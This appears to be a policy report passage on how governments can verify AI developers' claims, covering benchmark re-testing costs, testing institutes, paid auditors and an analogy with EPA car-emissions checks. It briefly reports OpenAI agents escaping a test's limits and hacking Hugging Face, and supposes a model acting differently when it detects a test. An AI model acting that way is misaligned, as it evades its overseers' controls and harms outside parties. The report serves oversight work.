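Only careful reading reliably catches a figure that measures the wrong quantity, because someone has to compare the figure with the decision it will inform. Even if an engineer confirmed Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median prompt, a grid planner couldn't multiply it by the number of prompts to get total energy use, because that requires the mean. The reading team needs one person who knows chips, one who knows AI tests and one who knows statistics. Much of their work will be writing to companies for missing details, such as the precision of a calculation or the number of runs behind a score. Companies don't have to answer, but officials can give less weight to a figure that the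 company won't explain.

The computing needed to re-run a test costs little. If a team runs the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond 16 times, at 10,000 tokens per answer and $25 per million tokens, it pays the developer $792. A week of one engineer's time costs about $8,700 at the rate above, so the team will spend far more on getting the harness right than on the model. It can build on Inspect, the free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), instead of writing a harness from scratch. The team can also run public tests that the developer left out, which exposes some selective publication.

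Held-out tests cost more because experts have to write and check every task. The number of tasks depends on how precise the score has to be:

tasks needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected score and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence. For an expected score of about 80% with a margin of 5 points, a tester needs 246 tasks. If each task takes an expert three hours at $100 an hour, the set costs about $74,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks and raises the cost to nearly $300,000. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon costs even more, because the experts are scarce and the work needs secure rooms and servers.

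IFP expects such tests to last many years before they need major changes, so that staff can move from building tests to running them. That seems optimistic, because CAISI changed the set of tests behind its ability scores between May and July 2026, and a test that every leading model passes can't distinguish between them. A government should budget for writing new tasks every year.

Difficult tests can also be expensive to run. UK AISI warned in July that cheap tests may understate how well a model can hack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Even in IFP's most generous plan, the 8% for computing comes to about $5.7 million a year. A government that runs out of computing money halfway through a test may report that a dangerous model is safe.

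Inspection is cheap. METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half full-time-equivalent staff 11 weeks, or about half a person-year, which comes to less than $190,000 at IFP's figure of $350,000 per person-year. At that rate, the 12 inspectors in the table could examine each of a dozen developers once a year and have time left to follow up. But METR had access only because Anthropic invited it, and a government inspector without legal powers would also need an invitation.

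### What exists in late 2026

Whittlestone and Clark proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments build permanent capacity to measure both what AI systems can do and how they affect society. They argued that law-making was too slow for the technology and that officials with their own measurements would notice dangers and opportunities sooner. No government then had an institute for testing advanced models. (Clark had recently co-founded Anthropic, whose models such institutes now test.)

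Governments have since built much of the capacity to test AI systems. Britain and the United States founded testing institutes in 2023, and the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. Governments have done less to measure AI's effects on society, though in October Britain's finance ministry announced £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

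| Body | Money | Staff | Access to unreleased models | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year, with a further £120 million announced | over 100 technical staff | by agreement | none of its own |
| CAISI | about $15 million in 2026 | enough money for about 33 people at IFP's rates | by agreement | none of its own |
| European Commission (AI Office) | about €9 million for outside testing help | over 125 in 2025, many on other work | can demand it | can demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and fine developers |

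UK AISI is the strongest of the three at testing. DSIT, its parent department, reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. AISI also has priority use of public computers worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury did not say how many years the extra £120 million has to cover, but spread over four years it would raise the budget by almost half.

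British ministers still rely on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. An institute whose access depends on a company's agreement can lose it when the company is embarrassed or short of time, which is when the government most needs that access.

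CAISI has less money and an uncertain future. Its 2026 budget combines up to $10 million from Congress with half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The president asked for $27 million for 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill the House science committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

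IFP estimates that a basic CAISI would need $26 million, and one that could do everything the administration has asked of it would need $84 million. By IFP's percentages, those budgets would pay for about 57 and 185 people. IFP also says the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as a share of the national budget. That figure looks too high. Britain's £66 million is about 0.005% of its roughly £1.35 trillion in public spending, and the same share of roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending is about $340 million. IFP may have used a different base, and its case for a bigger CAISI doesn't depend on this comparison.

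Like UK AISI, CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers. Its predecessor signed the first such agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST also runs its own held-out tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data.

The European Commission has the opposite problem, because it has the legal powers but fewer people who can test a model. Under the EU's AI Act it can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with assessing dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August,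 so nobody yet knows how well it will use them.

A government can buy expertise on chips from outside its AI testing body. National laboratories know how to test a supercomputer's speed before they accept it, and firms such as TechInsights can measure a transistor. But few AI testing bodies seem to have anyone who would know what to ask for.

Chip output and energy use get the least attention. The seven research areas that UK AISI gives as examples of its work don't cover hardware or electricity, and neither do the four workstreams in IFP's $84 million plan. Officials deciding on the H200 had estimates of Huawei's production that differed fifteenfold. Five analysts with access to customs records and suppliers' accounts would cost about $2.3 million a year and could have narrowed that range more than any benchmark could.

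To measure data centres' energy use, the US government has only its pilot surveys and the proposed national survey. The EU's returns cover more sites but have large gaps. With one member opposed, the House committee also approved a bill directing NIST to improve how data centres' energy and water use are measured. Luz Rivas wanted NIST to study the effects on nearby communities too, but she said the majority threatened to withdraw the bill if an amendment to add this came up.

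### Government testers, paid auditors or industry bodies

Government testers have two advantages that other testers lack. They can use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, and a legislature can give them the right to enter a company. They also have no customers to please.

However, politicians can interfere with them quickly, as CAISI's case shows. On 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter in which the senator asked two White House officials to let CAISI keep publishing its findings, after reports that it had been directed to stop. CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, but by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the administration had also renamed it CAISSI, the last three letters standing for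 "Standards for Super Intelligence", and its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office.

Government testers can also be too close to the industry. There are few experts, and most have worked for the companies. UK AISI's chief technology officer, for example, used to lead a team at OpenAI. In her letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is investing in it. A government should publish such ties next to its test results, even though they don't prove bias.

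Private auditors can hire faster and pay better than a ministry, and one good firm can serve several countries. METR's work on Anthropic is the best example so far of what private auditors can find. METR took no payment, but most auditors will need to be paid. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it the next year, so the auditor has a reason to please the company.

The United States is about to try this on a large scale. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor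 model safety'* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

The companies will therefore hire their auditors before the standards are available. A bigger worry is that an audit of controls may not check the figures at all. An auditor can truthfully confirm that a company followed its own testing procedure, even if the procedure was too weak to reveal a danger or the company published only its best results. An official who hears that a model "passed an audit" should ask whether the auditor ran any tests.

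Illinois has gone further and is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal duty stops a company from skipping the audit in a bad year, but doesn't by itself stop it from seeking out a lenient auditor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour established firms, but the question is a good one. The United States answered it for accounting in 2002 by creating a board that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. In about 46% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2023, they concluded that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately looks at riskier audits, so the overall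 rate is probably lower. Still, paid auditors evidently cut corners even in a mature profession with detailed standards, and AI auditing is less mature and lacks such standards.

Industry bodies such as MLCommons and SPEC know the products best, and their members are quick to spot each other's tricks. But the members also write the rules and can skip tests they expect to lose. Governments can reduce both problems cheaply. A ministry can require every bidder for a contract to enter all the relevant MLPerf tests. A national laboratory could join the MLPerf committee without submitting results and break tied votes.

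### How the United States checks car makers' figures

American car makers test their own cars under a procedure set by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in which a car runs on rollers through fixed driving cycles. The makers report their results to the EPA, which repeats about 15 to 20% of the tests at its own laboratory in Michigan, according to the government website fueleconomy.gov.

The checks do catch overstated figures. In 2012 an EPA audit led Hyundai and Kia to lower the fuel economy figures on their labels, mostly by one or two miles per gallon but in one case by six. The government alleged that they had chosen favourable results from a large number of tests instead of averaging them. In 2014 the companies agreed to pay a $100 million penalty over about 1.2 million cars and to give up emission credits worth more than $200 million.

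A sample works because the company doesn't know which figures the government will pick. Suppose a developer publishes 20 benchmark scores, k of them badly inflated, and the government re-tests four at random:

chance of picking an inflated score = 1 − C(20 − k, 4) / C(20, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If five scores are inflated, the chance is 72%. If only one is inflated, the chance is 20%, so the fine has to be large enough to deter inflation despite those low odds.

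Re-testing a sample of scores is a good defence against large exaggerations but a poor one against small ones. A single re-test like Epoch AI's would detect an added 2 points about one time in nine. If a developer added 2 points to all 20 scores, re-testing four of them would flag at least one only about 38% of the time.

The prescribed procedure probably does more good than the re-testing. Every maker has to run the same test under the same conditions and report the result, so it is much harder for them to choose favourable conditions or publish only their best results. AI developers have no such obligation, so re-testing 20% of their scores would mostly confirm numbers that are accurate but flattering.

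A company can design its product to pass a fixed test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the laboratory test and switched on the full emission controls only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. An AI model might likewise behave differently when it detects a test, which is one more reason for a government to keep some of its tests secret.

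Car tests can also stay the same for decades, while AI benchmarks often become useless within a year or two. A law that named a particular benchmark would soon require everyone to run an obsolete test. The law should instead name the office that chooses the tests and require it to publish its list before each round.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

The EPA charges car makers a fee for each certificate of compliance. The money goes to the Treasury, so a maker that dislikes its results cannot switch to another tester. An AI regulator could similarly collect a levy from developers and use it to pay private auditors that the regulator assigns. Charging 12 developers $1 million each would cover more than twice the cost of the inspection team in the table. The companies would object to paying for an auditor they didn't choose, but the levy would be trivial compared with the cost of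 training a model.

The tester should choose the tests, with advice from the developer on how to run the model. CAISI did this when it used DeepSeek's recommended settings. If the developer wants to show its model's performance with a special harness, the tester can run the model with and without it and publish both scores.

Publication is the hardest of the three to settle. Some results would be dangerous to publish, such as a working method for attacking a power station. An executive order of 2 June told three US agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability. As Budd's letter notes, the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. In August, the White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published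 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

With that much secrecy, the public has to trust officials instead of companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith", and the same applies to a government's unpublished test scores. A legislature could let the tester withhold dangerous details and genuine trade secrets but require it to publish, by a fixed deadline, which models it tested, on what subjects, and whether the results contradicted the developer's claims. Neither the company nor a minister should be able to veto that summary.

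### A plan for a mid-sized country

Suppose a country of 20 million people has no leading AI developer and can spend $8 million a year, and each employee costs $200,000 on average. It can do the two cheapest levels properly and buy a share of the others, but it cannot copy UK AISI.

| Task | Staff | Staff cost | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading claims | 4 | $0.8 million | – | $0.8 million |
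| Re-running public tests | 8 | $1.6 million | $1.0 million for computing | $2.6 million |
| Held-out tests for national needs | 6 | $1.2 million | $1.0 million for experts and computing | $2.2 million |
| Electricity and chips | 3 | $0.6 million | $0.3 million for teardown reports | $0.9 million |
| Joint inspections with allies | 2 | $0.4 million | $0.6 million | $1.0 million |
| Reserve for urgent tests | – | – | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
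| Total | 23 | $4.6 million | $3.4 million | $8.0 million |

The country should hire the readers first, because they will show which company figures its ministries use. The energy ministry may depend on three or four, and the health ministry on one. The testers can then start with those figures instead of testing every new model.

The held-out tests should cover what no foreign institute will test, such as the national language, tax rules and benefit claims. Suppose a company offers the welfare ministry a model that scores 92% on a public test of legal reasoning. The team re-runs that test in a week and gets 91%, which confirms the claim. It then gives the model 300 old benefit cases, with names removed, that officials have already decided and checked. The model gets 71% right, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Within a few weeks, the ministry has learned that the public test score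 was the wrong figure for judging how well the model handles benefit cases. Where it can, the team should run the cases on servers it controls, so that they stay secret and can be used to test the next bidder's model.

For dangerous abilities, the country should rely on UK AISI and other allied institutes rather than build its own biological or hacking tests. It can offer something in return, such as tests in its own language or a few engineers on loan. It should ask at least two institutes, in case one falls silent as CAISI did.

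Three people should be enough to cover electricity and chips because utilities already own the meters. The team would collect the readings, ask about on-site generators and compare the totals with developers' applications for new connections. It can buy a chip teardown when a decision depends on one. The $300,000 is a guess, which the team should replace with a quote in the first month.

The country is unlikely to be able to inspect a foreign developer on its own, because the company can refuse or leave a small market. If five such countries contributed $1 million each, their $5 million would nearly pay for the inspection team in the first table, and their combined market would be 100 million people. If they belong to the EU, they can instead lend their experts to the Commission, which already has the legal powers but lacks the staff.

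Until then, the government can use its own contracts. Every contract for an AI service should let the government test the exact version it is buying, require the supplier to give notice when it changes that version, and let the government publish the scores. These clauses need no new law, so the government can put them into its next contract.
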